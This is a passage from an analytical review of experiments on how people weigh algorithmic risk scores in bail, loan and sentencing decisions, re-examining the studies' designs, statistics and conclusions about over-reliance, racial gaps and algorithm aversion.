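In some of these experiments, people moved their predictions most of the way to the score. In others, they hardly ever changed their predictions, or they followed the score without becoming more accurate. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments were designed.

| Experiment | First answer recorded? | What participants saw | What they gave | Result |
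|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | No | True score, as a percentage | A percentage | Moved 61% of the way to the score |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Yes | True prediction, yes or no | Yes or no | Switched in 23% of disagreements |
| Vaccaro, real scores | No | True COMPAS score | A rating, and yes or no | No gain in accuracy |
| Vaccaro, shifted scores | No | COMPAS score moved by three points | A rating | Ratings differed by 57% of the gap in scores |

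Yes-or-no questions can miss a score's influence. Suppose a participant thinks a defendant's risk is 20%, sees a score of 60% and moves to 44%. The weight of advice is 0.6, but the participant would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question both times. Yes-or-no questions also miss changes in confidence. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, participants were about a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the advice matched their first answer than when it didn't, although some of that gap may be because the matching cases were easier.

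Vaccaro's participants could follow shifted scores closely and still gain no accuracy from real ones, because a score affects accuracy on a yes-or-no question only when it changes someone's answer, and a change from right to wrong cancels one from wrong to right. COMPAS scores are also harder to use than the percentages in Green and Chen's experiment, because they are ranks.

Recording a first answer probably lowers reliance too. People who see the score straight away can start from it, but those who have just answered "no" may be reluctant to change their answer a few seconds later. About half of the participants who described their strategy to Green and Chen said they had used the score as a baseline. Kennedy and colleagues, who recorded a first forecast, found that most people gave the advice less than half the weight. But these experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison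 to isolate the effect of a first answer. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tested that effect directly in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021).

False scores seem to have influenced participants about as much as true ones. Participants moved 61% of the way to a true score in one experiment, and their ratings tracked false scores by 57% in another. The two measures differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it fits with participants' inability to judge how accurate the tool had been. If people respond to a score but can't assess its quality, they will rely too little on a good score and too much on a bad one.

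### Experiments since 2022

Two recent papers support that account. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed predictions from Fogliato's experiment, in which lay people predicted whether offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested, with help from a formula that was right 67% of the time. It compared those predictions with a simulated procedure in which one person and the formula answered separately, and a second person, who had not seen the formula's answer, settled any disagreement.

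The simulated procedure was right 5.8 percentage points more often than people who saw the formula's prediction and could revise their own. The gain was 11.5 points for the least accurate third of participants and only 0.4 points for the most accurate third. The procedure's drawback is that it needed a second person in 38% of cases.

Berger and colleagues trace the gain mainly to people's reluctance to change their minds. Across ten datasets, most of them about other subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos, people who disagreed with a prediction adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but they rejected so much good advice that a fresh opinion from someone else worked better.

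In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 American participants decide whether to grant parole, using profiles based on the Broward County data. The advice participants received was worthless by design, because it was right exactly half the time. Someone who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50% of cases, but participants agreed with it in 59%. Following it blindly about 18% of the time and ignoring it otherwise would produce the same rate.

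The best weight for random advice is zero, so participants over-relied on it by the accuracy standard. This barely reduced their accuracy, which was about 60% without the advice and 59% with it. Participants had no obvious way to discover that the advice was useless.

The evidence on race is mixed. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports that a follow-up found disparate interactions in both bail and loan predictions, under all six ways of presenting the score. Vaccaro found that real COMPAS scores shifted participants' predictions in favour of white defendants relative to Black defendants, but did not make the predictions more accurate.

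Daish and colleagues report that racial gaps in accuracy shrank when participants had racially balanced advice. The gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points without advice, 17 with it, and 11 when a chart about the system's possible bias accompanied it. But participants judged 8 candidates without advice, 16 with it, and 32 with the advice and chart, and small samples can produce large gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time and had no racial bias would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points on tasks of these lengths. The longer tasks may therefore explain the apparent improvement.

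*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who predicted reoffending with AI assistance. People working in groups made fairer decisions by one criterion, equal accuracy across different groups of defendants. They were also more willing to credit the AI for correct decisions. Neither result establishes that they weighed the AI's advice more appropriately than individuals did.

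Nearly all of this evidence is American. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on algorithmic risk assessment in general as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States. Even European teams, such as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in Germany and Daish and colleagues in Wales, have recruited Americans to judge defendants from Florida. Daish's team chose American participants because other English speakers in pilot tests struggled to follow American descriptions of crimes.

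Judges may also respond differently from the public. Green and Chen note that judges know more about pretrial risk and usually receive more information about the tool. Expertise tends to make people less willing to take advice, and in a survey that Green and Chen cite, fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could.

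## Whether seeing a score changes how much risk counts in a detention decision

A judge might estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, then see a score of 60% and order detention. The judge may have raised the estimate, or may still think the risk is about 40% but now consider that enough to justify jail. The judge may also have both raised the estimate and lowered the level of risk needed for detention.

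Supporters of risk scores usually say that the scores improve estimates of risk and let judges decide how much that risk should count. If seeing a score also makes judges give risk more weight, the scores change bail policy without a vote by any legislature.

Researchers cannot tell from court records which change took place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this kind of difficulty the "omitted payoff" problem, in which researchers cannot work out a judge's estimate of risk from a decision that also reflects other considerations.

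### Separate groups for predicting and deciding

Earlier experiments by Starr and by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan recorded only the sentences that law students and judges chose, so they could not show whether a score had changed participants' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the two effects with 2,140 members of the American public, recruited online in May 2020. Of these, 1,040 worked on pretrial cases and the rest on applications for home improvement loans.

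The obvious solution is to ask each participant for both an estimate and a decision. But asking people to estimate risk draws their attention to risk, which is the very effect the researchers wanted to measure. They therefore divided the pretrial participants into four groups:

| | Profile only | Profile and score |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictors** (about a quarter) | Estimated the risk of 40 defendants | Estimated the risk of 40 defendants |
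| **Deciders** (about three quarters) | Released or detained 30 defendants | Released or detained 30 defendants |

All four groups saw defendants from the same set of 300. The profiles contained much the same facts as in the researchers' 2019 experiment, and the score was again a percentage chance of a missed court date or rearrest. It came without a recommendation. A tutorial explained that risk is only one consideration in a bail decision, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

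For each defendant, Green and Chen separately averaged about 18 predictions made without the score and about 18 made with it. They used each average as the risk perceived by the deciders who saw the same information. If the score changed only people's estimates, a perceived risk of 50% should lead to the same detention rate whether or not the deciders saw a score. Green and Chen attribute any difference to a change in how people weigh risk.

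### Working through the fitted model

A logistic regression related detention to perceived risk. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. With r as perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is r = 3, the fitted lines are:

without the score: log-odds = −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: log-odds = −3.88 + 0.87r

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns the result back into a probability.

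| Perceived risk | Log-odds without the score | Chance of detention | Log-odds with the score | Chance of detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.74 + 1.80 = −0.94 | 28% | −3.88 + 2.61 = −1.27 | 22% |
| 60% | −2.74 + 3.60 = 0.86 | 70% | −3.88 + 5.22 = 1.34 | 79% |

Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 (e^0.60) without the score and by 2.39 (e^0.87) with it.

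The two lines cross where −2.74 + 0.60r = −3.88 + 0.87r, so r is 4.2 and the perceived risk is about 42%. Participants who saw the score were less likely to detain than those who didn't when perceived risk was below that point, and more likely to when it was above.

In the model, participants were equally likely to detain or release when the log-odds were zero. This happened at a perceived risk of 46% without the score (2.74 ÷ 0.60) and 45% with it (3.88 ÷ 0.87). So the score barely changed the level of risk at which detention became the more likely choice, but it made participants more sensitive to risk, and their decisions on either side of that level became more clear-cut.

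### Less detention and a wider racial gap

Showing the score reduced the average detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1% and the false positive rate from 26.9% to 24.4%. The share of decisions that detained defendants who went on to miss court or be rearrested, or released those who did not, rose from 56.7% to 58.4%. Green and Chen call this share "accuracy," and the quotation marks are warranted. Only 36% of the 300 defendants violated the terms of their release, so releasing everyone would have been "accurate" 64% of the time.

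Average detention fell more for white defendants, from 38.7% to 35.9%, than for Black defendants, from 47.7% to 45.5%. The paper reports that the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, but these averages imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

A steeper curve can widen the gap even if participants treat defendants of equal perceived risk the same way. With the score, perceived risk averaged 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. In the fitted model, the chance of detention at 35.7% is about four percentage points lower with the score than without it. At 40.7%, close to where the curves cross, it is only about one point lower.

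To isolate the effect of changing the weight given to risk, the researchers simulated decisions about 4,375 other defendants. When the score changed only the estimates of risk, the simulated detention rates, accuracy and false positive rate stayed the same. When it also changed the weight given to risk, detention fell by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.4%. If the simulation is right, the change in weight caused both the wider gap and the improvements.

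The paper reports the wider gap as highly significant, but the test compares 1,000 simulation runs that all use the same fitted models, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in those models.

In the loans experiment, by contrast, seeing the score lowered average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the rejection rate stayed at about 22% to 23%. At a given perceived risk, participants who saw the score had about twice the odds of rejecting an applicant, but they were hardly more sensitive to increases in risk.

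### What participants thought they were doing

Participants didn't seem to notice that they weighed risk differently after seeing a score. After the pretrial task, participants who had made detention decisions divided 100 points among four goals according to how much a judge should value each. Those who had seen the score gave an average of 29.9 points to incapacitation, the goal closest to reducing risk, and 26.7 to freedom. Those who had not seen it gave 30.9 and 25.8. None of the differences was statistically significant. On a separate question, participants who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk.

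Green and Chen take this as a sign that the score influenced people without their knowledge. But the points question was about what a judge should value, not what participants had just done, so someone could have noticed a change and still given the same answer. The answers also fit the possibility that participants' values had not changed and there was nothing to notice.

### How the curve could steepen without a change in values

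Perceived risk in this experiment is an average of other people's estimates. Those estimates varied widely, with a typical standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for a single defendant. If a defendant's average is 60%, some deciders would therefore think the risk is 40% and others 80%.

Suppose every decider detains any defendant whose risk they estimate at above 45%, whether or not they see a score. Suppose also that their estimates for one defendant form a bell curve with an average of 60% and, without a score, a standard deviation of 28 points. The average is 15 points above the threshold, or 0.54 standard deviations, so about 70% of deciders detain. If seeing a score reduces the standard deviation to 19 points but leaves the average at 60%, the same 15 points equal 0.79 standard deviations, and about 79% detain. The detention rate rises by nine points even though the deciders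 still apply the same rule.

| Average perceived risk | Fitted model, no score | Fixed rule, spread of 28 | Fitted model, with score | Fixed rule, spread of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 28% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| 80% | 89% | 89% | 95% | 97% |

The fixed rule reproduces both curves closely, but this isn't evidence that it is the true explanation, because the example uses spreads that make the curves match. Those spreads are still plausible, since they average 23.5 points and the paper reports about 22 for the two conditions together.

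The paper does not report the spread separately for people who did and didn't see the score, so it is unknown whether the score narrowed the spread by a third. Some narrowing seems likely, because participants in the same researchers' earlier bail experiment moved about 61% of the way to the score on average. If every participant had moved that far, the spread would have shrunk by 61%. People differ in how much they use a score, so the real reduction would be smaller.

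*Better Together?* (2025), a paper on an algorithm for child protection workers, includes a formal model of a similar process. In that model, the algorithm makes workers' estimates of each child's risk less noisy and therefore more accurate, which reduces harm even if the workers don't care more about risk than before.

Two facts count against this explanation. First, the regression already allows for some participants being harsher overall, which accounts for part of the disagreement, so the remaining disagreement about particular defendants would have to shrink by more than the example suggests. Second, the score moved people's estimates much further in the loans experiment, but the slope only rose from 0.60 to 0.65, a change that could easily be chance. If a score steepens the curve by making estimates more uniform, the loans curve should have steepened too, unless the loan deciders made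 little use of the score.

### What the paper's appendix answers

Appendix D of the paper considers four other explanations for the results, but not the possibility that the score made individual estimates more uniform. The closest explanation it considers is that the score made people more confident in their estimates. Green and Chen accept that greater confidence would produce the pattern they found in the pretrial cases, but they argue that it would not explain the loans results and that participants who saw the score didn't rate themselves as more confident. They add that greater confidence would in any case have the same effect as giving risk more weight, because perceived risk would more strongly determine who goes to jail.

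These replies don't settle the question of uniformity. People can come to agree more without feeling any surer, so the confidence ratings don't help answer it. The last reply is correct about the effect on defendants, since detention would depend more on average perceived risk whatever the cause. But in the fixed-rule example, no decider gives risk more weight. The outcome just depends less on which decider a defendant gets, and many people would call that an improvement.

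The appendix addresses the possibility that the score influenced predictors more than deciders, which could also make the curve look steeper. A missed court date added about 28 points to predictors' risk estimates without the score and about 20 with it. If deciders ignored the score and kept detaining people with a missed court date as often as before, the same difference in detention rates would correspond to 20 points of perceived risk instead of 28. The slope would then look 1.4 times as steep, which is close to the 1.45-fold increase in the fitted slope.

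Independent evidence gives some reason to suspect such a difference. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the rearrest experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which some participants gave probabilities and others gave yes-or-no answers. With the algorithm's help, participants who gave probabilities beat the benchmark for unaided people, while those who answered yes or no roughly matched it.

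In the loans data, the score lowered perceived risk for 92.3% of applicants, but nearly half of those applicants were more likely to be rejected when deciders saw the score. Green and Chen think it implausible that the same score would lower predictors' estimates and raise deciders' estimates for so many applicants.

The data are compatible with deciders using the score much less than predictors did. If deciders had made little use of it, chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half. The design implies only about 40 decisions per applicant in each condition, so individual rejection rates would vary a lot by chance. Rejection fell for 52% of these applicants, which is close to an even split. Deciders did make some use of the score, since rejections tended to fall more for applicants whose perceived risk had fallen more.

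Another piece of evidence in the paper has a similar problem. Among the pretrial defendants whose perceived risk fell when people saw the score, only 59.3% had a lower detention rate, which the researchers treat as a sign that changes in estimates did not carry through to decisions. But each defendant's average estimate had a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between two averages had a standard error of about 7, while the average change was less than 2. With that much chance variation, changes in estimates would match changes in detention poorly even if people gave risk the same weight with and without the score.

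The appendix is more convincing against the idea that the score simply added random noise to decisions. Noise would flatten the curve, but the pretrial curve got steeper.

So the experiment gives good evidence that the score changed how detention rates relate to average estimates of risk, but it doesn't establish that individual deciders gave risk more weight. The researchers could test the uniformity explanation by comparing how much the predictions they have already collected vary with and without the score. A new experiment could ask deciders to estimate the defendants' risk only after making all their decisions, so that the question couldn't affect those decisions.

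### Why a score might really change the weighing

The alternative explanations don't rule out a real change, which could plausibly happen in two ways. One is that people give more weight to information presented as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments on trade-offs. In one, participants chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. The better-rated hotel was chosen by 51.6% of participants when ratings appeared as numbers and prices as rows of symbols, compared with 33.0% when the formats were swapped.

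A bail decision with a risk score has the same imbalance, because risk is quantified but liberty is not. Chang and colleagues argue that numbers make people more sensitive to differences by making them easier to compare, which would produce a steeper curve. But none of the experiments they describe in detail involved bail, and the profiles in the pretrial experiment already included numbers, such as counts of past arrests.

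The other possibility is that people treat a high score as advice to detain, even when it comes without a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who minds a mistake more after going against the algorithm. Suppose a judge gives a cost of 45 to jailing someone harmless and 55 to releasing someone who reoffends. The judge should then detain when the risk is above 45 ÷ (45 + 55), or 45%. Now add an extra cost of 20 for any mistake made against the algorithm's advice:

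- If the algorithm suggests detention, the judge detains above 45 ÷ (45 + 55 + 20), or 37.5%.
- If it suggests release, the judge detains only above (45 + 20) ÷ (45 + 55 + 20), or about 54%.

A judge who thinks this way will detain more high-scoring defendants and release more low-scoring ones, even when the score hasn't changed the judge's estimate of the risk. This would be over-reliance, because the judge may follow the algorithm despite having good private information that it is wrong.

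Real judges have a reason to think this way, since a release that goes badly is easier to defend if the algorithm supported it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which fits this account. Online participants face no such blame, so the model would apply to them only in its psychological version, in which people feel worse about a mistake if they made it by departing from a suggested default.

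### Whether a steeper curve is over-reliance

Even a real change in how participants weigh risk would be over-reliance only if they ended up giving it too much weight, and the experiment has no standard for the right amount. The slope of 0.60 describes how people weighed risk without help, which isn't necessarily correct. Real judges may respond to risk too weakly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%.

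The experiment also could not show whether seeing a score makes people give less weight to facts about a defendant that favour release, because the profiles included nothing about a defendant's job, children or health. Participants could consider liberty only as a general principle that applied equally to everyone.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to a replication is the researchers' own check of whether the pandemic had changed how online participants behaved. They ran a smaller version with 240 people in December 2019 and again with 250 people in May 2020, using the same 100 defendants. Detention rates for individual defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two rounds, and the relationship between perceived risk, the score and detention did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the pattern is stable among online participants.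 But in both rounds the researchers inferred deciders' perceived risk from other people's predictions, so the results cannot establish whether seeing the score changed how much weight deciders gave to risk.

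## Whether the same advice gets more weight from an algorithm than from a person

Comparing decisions with and without a score cannot show whether it matters that an algorithm produced the score, because people might move just as far toward the same number if a colleague suggested it. Automation bias would lead people to give the algorithm's advice more weight than the colleague's, while algorithm aversion would lead them to give it less.

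Researchers test this by giving every participant the same advice and varying only its stated source. For example, some participants read that an algorithm estimated a defendant's risk at 60%, while others read that the estimate came from an experienced judge. Since the number is the same and the researchers assign the source at random, any systematic difference in how much weight participants give the advice must come from the way the source was described.

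Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) describe a literature in which people often reject algorithmic advice that would help them, but occasionally over-rely on it for quantitative tasks that require expertise, which would include forecasting reoffending.

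### Legal professionals forecasting reoffending

Kennedy and colleagues used this design with their 1,019 respondents from policing and law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals and 29% had worked in law enforcement, and some people were in more than one group. Only 2.8%, or about 29 people, had been judges.

Respondents judged eight defendants from Broward County, and each profile gave only the defendant's sex, age, current charge, number of past convictions and juvenile record. The researchers chose defendants with COMPAS scores between 3 and 8, to avoid obvious cases. The advice came from one of three sources:

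- a survey of 286 "people like yourself"
- a judge with more than 10 years of experience in criminal cases
- an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had built from thousands of past defendant records

The judge's advice got 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's got 6% more than the judge's. These figures appear to be differences on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the judge's advice had a weight of 0.30, the algorithm's would have 0.36. With those weights, someone who first forecast 40% and then saw advice of 70% would move to 49% if it came from the judge and about 51% if it came from the algorithm. When the researchers instead measured how far the final forecast was from the advice, forecasts were about one percentage point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

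Across all three sources combined, 79% of respondents gave the advice less than half the weight, so their reluctance to follow it was not specific to algorithms. One lawyer with almost 40 years in practice, who had received the judge's advice, remarked that a current district judge "was in diapers when I passed the bar."

The results didn't differ detectably between police, paralegals and lawyers, but the researchers left judges out of that comparison because there were only 29. If they had split evenly between the sources, there would have been about ten judges for each. Even if judges' average weights had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the difference between two groups of ten would have a margin of error of about 0.18, three times the effect in the full sample. The experiment is therefore evidence about people who work in and around courts, most of whom never decide bail or sentences.

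### The same task with the public

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward had already run experiments of this type with the public for *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2019). Participants trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even after reading that humans were just as good at the task. Kennedy and colleagues compare their results with those of the national-sample experiment in the version published in 2022.

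In *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner and Kennedy (2022) gave the task to 395 online workers. On average, the workers gave a weight of 0.16 to a survey of other online workers, 0.23 to the judge and 0.29 to the algorithm.

| | Legal and police professionals | National sample | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
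| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Share giving the advice less than half the weight | 79% | 72% | Not reported |

All three groups gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the judge's, by about the same margin, so legal experience doesn't seem to have made people more averse to algorithms. The professionals were a little less willing to take advice in general and gave the survey less weight relative to the judge. But Ryan Kennedy worked on all three experiments, which used very similar materials, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

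The source of the advice explained only about 3% of the variation in how much weight the online workers gave it, and most of the variation came from other differences between people and cases. After seeing the algorithm's advice, participants were still about 21 percentage points away from it on average, compared with about 24 for the judge's advice and 27 for the survey's.

The algorithm's advantage over the survey was larger among people who more enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. For each extra point on a five-point scale of this trait, the algorithm's advantage grew by 0.09 and the judge's advantage grew by 0.05. If people followed the algorithm mainly to save themselves effort, the opposite pattern would be more likely. However, the researchers measured the trait with only two questions.

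### What else the descriptions told people

The three descriptions differed in more than whether the adviser was human. The algorithm's description mentioned thousands of past records and a statistical analysis, the judge's mentioned years of experience, and the survey's gave only the number of people. Kennedy and colleagues say they tried to leave out anything that might suggest past accuracy, but a reader could still reasonably infer that an adviser with thousands of records knows more than one judge. That reader might give the same extra weight to a human statistician who had studied those records.

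A cleaner test would tell participants that the algorithm and the judge have the same track record, such as being right about 68% of similar defendants. If participants still gave the algorithm more weight, it would be harder to explain this as a reasonable inference that the algorithm is more accurate.

The survey's description is also ambiguous. To a lawyer, "people like yourself" could mean other lawyers or ordinary members of the public, and the paper describes the source both as respondents' peers and as a survey of the public. The professionals' low opinion of the survey is hard to interpret without knowing which group they had in mind.

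### Whether the algorithm got too much weight

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a colleague's and still give both too little weight. In the earlier example, where the score was more accurate than the person and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the score was 0.86. If the advice comes from a judge who is exactly as accurate as the person, the best weight is 0.50. Someone who gave the algorithm 0.29 and the judge 0.23, as the online workers did on average, would give both too little weight and favour the algorithm by less than its accuracy justified.

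These figures are illustrative, but the general point doesn't depend on them. An algorithm that is more accurate than a colleague deserves more weight, so giving its advice more weight can be a sign of good judgment.

Participants in all three groups gave the least weight to advice that was said to come from a survey, which may have been a bigger mistake. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out much of their individual error, which helps explain why lay people's pooled predictions could match COMPAS. Advice that really came from such a survey might have deserved more weight than a single judge's opinion.

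Some evidence also points to misplaced trust. Waggoner and Kennedy gave some participants advice based on COMPAS scores and others advice chosen at random, and found no difference in the results. As in Daish and colleagues' parole experiment, participants who followed the random advice over-relied on it but had little chance of detecting the problem. Some random values would have been implausible, though. The sample wording in the paper gives a defendant an 80% risk of committing another felony, and one of the eight defendants was a 22-year-old man charged with disorderly conduct who had no previous convictions. A participant shown that figure for that defendant would have had good reason to ignore the advice.

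None of these experiments reports a group that forecast twice without any advice. Some people change their answer when asked again, and because the weight of advice doesn't account for the direction of a change, the measured weights may overstate how much the advice influenced people. This matters less for comparisons between sources, since changes unrelated to the advice should be about as common whichever source people saw.

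### Advice about the sentence itself

The algorithm had less influence when it recommended a punishment. In another task, Kennedy and colleagues asked the same professionals to sentence a defendant who had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to transport cocaine. The defendant had no criminal history and had accepted responsibility. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but a judge could go above or below that. An adviser described the defendant as low risk and recommended two years. The adviser was a prosecutor, a probation officer, an experienced judge or an algorithm developed by judges and computer scientists.

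Respondents chose sentences closest to the recommendation when it came from the prosecutor or the probation officer. When it came from the judge or the algorithm, they stayed further away, by about the same distance for each. (In a separate task about a search warrant, facial recognition software and an eyewitness persuaded respondents about equally, and both did better than an anonymous informant.)

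The researchers suggest that people who trust an algorithm to forecast may not trust it to judge, and that respondents may have been sceptical because American courts did not yet use algorithms to recommend sentence lengths. Neither idea explains why the human judge's advice was no more persuasive than the algorithm's. The researchers also suggest that a recommendation for leniency is more persuasive from someone who would normally want a harsher sentence, which fits the prosecutor's result better.

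The familiarity of the adviser's role may also have influenced respondents. Probation officers and prosecutors routinely recommend sentences, but it is unusual for a second judge to evaluate a case and advise the first. If this explanation is right, respondents gave more weight to advisers whose job is to advise, and whether the adviser was human mattered less.

This task is weaker evidence about reliance than the forecasts. Respondents gave only one answer, so the researchers could measure how far each sentence was from the advice but not how much the advice had changed anyone's answer. The task also used only one case and one recommendation, two years, which was well below the guideline range. Respondents might react differently to an algorithm that recommended 15 years. And since the adviser gave both a risk rating and a sentence, someone could have accepted the rating and still thought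 that two years was too short for the crime.

### Stated distrust and actual use

After the forecasting task, Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents why they had or hadn't trusted the advice. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's, while another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but had given the algorithm's forecasts no weight.

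The researchers conclude that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, as did earlier research they cite on other computer systems. A handful of striking examples is weak support for this, since any large survey will include some people whose comments don't match their answers. The paper doesn't report how closely stated and actual trust were related across the whole sample.

The averages are also less contradictory than the examples. A computer analysis of the comments found slightly more positive feeling toward the algorithm's advice than toward the judge's or the survey's, so the algorithm ranked first in both comments and behaviour. But comments were more negative than positive when the researchers asked a general question about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" form of aversion in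 which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Someone with that attitude could still use a specific piece of algorithmic advice.

A respondent can also doubt an algorithm and, without contradiction, move a quarter of the way toward its forecast. The same respondent may doubt the judge even more. Attitude surveys are therefore weak evidence of how judges use scores, because judges who doubt that a statistical tool can predict risk better than they can may still use one.

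### An expert, a checklist and machine learning

The master's thesis *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021) reports two experiments in which members of the public objected to machine learning but made much the same decisions with it as with other methods. Design problems in both experiments make this similarity hard to interpret.

In the first, 361 Americans read about a man convicted of setting fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist scanned his brain and testified that he was at low or high risk of reoffending. Half read that the neuroscientist had judged the risk from experience, and the other half read that a machine learning program had analysed the scan. On a nine-point scale, participants rated using the program as less ethical than using the expert's judgment (3.75 compared with 4.48). The punishments they recommended didn't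 differ between the two groups.

But punishments also didn't differ significantly between participants who read that the man was at low risk and those who read that he was at high risk. Since the risk finding had no clear effect on punishment, its source was unlikely to have one either, so the similar punishments don't show that people relied equally on the expert and the program.

Participants rated the man's likelihood of reoffending at 6.31 out of nine after a low-risk finding and 7.05 after a high-risk one, and the increase wasn't detectably different for the expert and the program. The findings therefore changed perceived risk without clearly changing the punishment. Participants were also much more willing to believe a high-risk finding than a low-risk one, which suggests that they accepted advice more readily when it matched their own view of the man.

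The comparison between human and machine was also weak because the same neuroscientist took the scan and presented the result in both versions. Fine acknowledges that participants may have credited the neuroscientist with the program's finding.

In the second experiment, 447 people set bail in three cases of alleged arson, embezzlement and indecent exposure. Each case used a different assessment method: an interview with a forensic psychologist, a checklist that assigned points for more than 30 risk factors, or a machine learning program. Fine asked participants to imagine that the assessment had found each defendant "generally low risk."

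| | Psychologist | Checklist | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How ethical the method is (1 to 9) | 5.60 | 5.48 | 5.20 |
| How strongly they would recommend it (0 to 100) | 72 | 64 | 54 |
| Estimated chance of returning to court if released without bail | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Average bail, among those who set an amount | $26,109 | $16,323 | $29,349 |

Participants were clearly less willing to recommend machine learning, but the method had no detectable effect on their estimates of whether the defendant would return to court or on their choice between release, bail and jail. Bail amounts were higher with machine learning than with the checklist. Fine thinks this may be a fluke, which is plausible because the amounts varied enormously, the study tested eight outcomes, and this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

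Every defendant was low risk, and no participants decided without an assessment, so the experiment cannot show how much any of the three methods influenced people. Participants may have relied on all three equally or ignored them all. They estimated that a supposedly low-risk defendant had only a 57% chance of returning to court, which suggests they gave the assessments little weight.

Of Fine's three methods, the checklist is closest to the tools most courts use. The Public Safety Assessment is a table of points, and a judge who objects to artificial intelligence may not object to that. Experiments that describe the source as machine learning may therefore overstate how much resistance real risk scores would meet.

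## Experiments in which judges and law students choose a sentence

Unlike forecasting tasks, sentencing experiments can test whether a risk score leads people to neglect how blameworthy the defendant is. Few researchers have run such experiments, and even fewer have recruited judges; an early one used law students.

### Two jewel thieves

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, suspected that risk scores would make risk count for more in judges' decisions. This was a response to the common defence that judges have always guessed at offenders' risk and a score merely replaces a rough guess with a better one. Starr reasoned that a judge who knows how hard it is to predict crime may put little weight on a hunch but trust a figure that looks scientific. A score in the file may also remind the judge that the state expects risk to matter.

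In the experiment, 83 criminal law students sentenced two men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Each man had one earlier conviction, for underage drinking. Robert was a married, college-educated executive in a jewellery chain who was worried about the cost of his daughters' education. He stole jewels from the chain's stores and replaced them with fakes. William was 21, single, unemployed and alcoholic, and had dropped out of high school. He grabbed some items on impulse when he saw an open display case. Robert's crime looks worse because he planned it and deceived the customers who bought the fakes, but William looks more likely to offend again.

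The students could choose any sentence from 0 to 20 years, and Starr did not tell them which aims of punishment to put first. Forty of them also read a paragraph with the men's results on a fictional risk instrument, "low risk" for Robert and "moderate-to-high risk" for William.

| Who got the longer sentence | Without the score (43 students) | With the score (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert | 17 (40%) | 8 (20%) |
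| Neither | 13 (30%) | 9 (23%) |
| William | 13 (30%) | 23 (58%) |

With the score, William's average sentence was about 0.8 years longer and Robert's about 0.9 years shorter. The difference between the two men's sentences shifted by 1.67 years, about a third of the average sentence of five years. The average across both men hardly changed.

Such a small study could detect the shift because each student sentenced both men. A harsh student gives both men longer sentences, which has little effect on the difference between them. The study is fairly good evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size, because the shift had a standard error of 0.61 years and the data are consistent with anything from about six months to almost three years.

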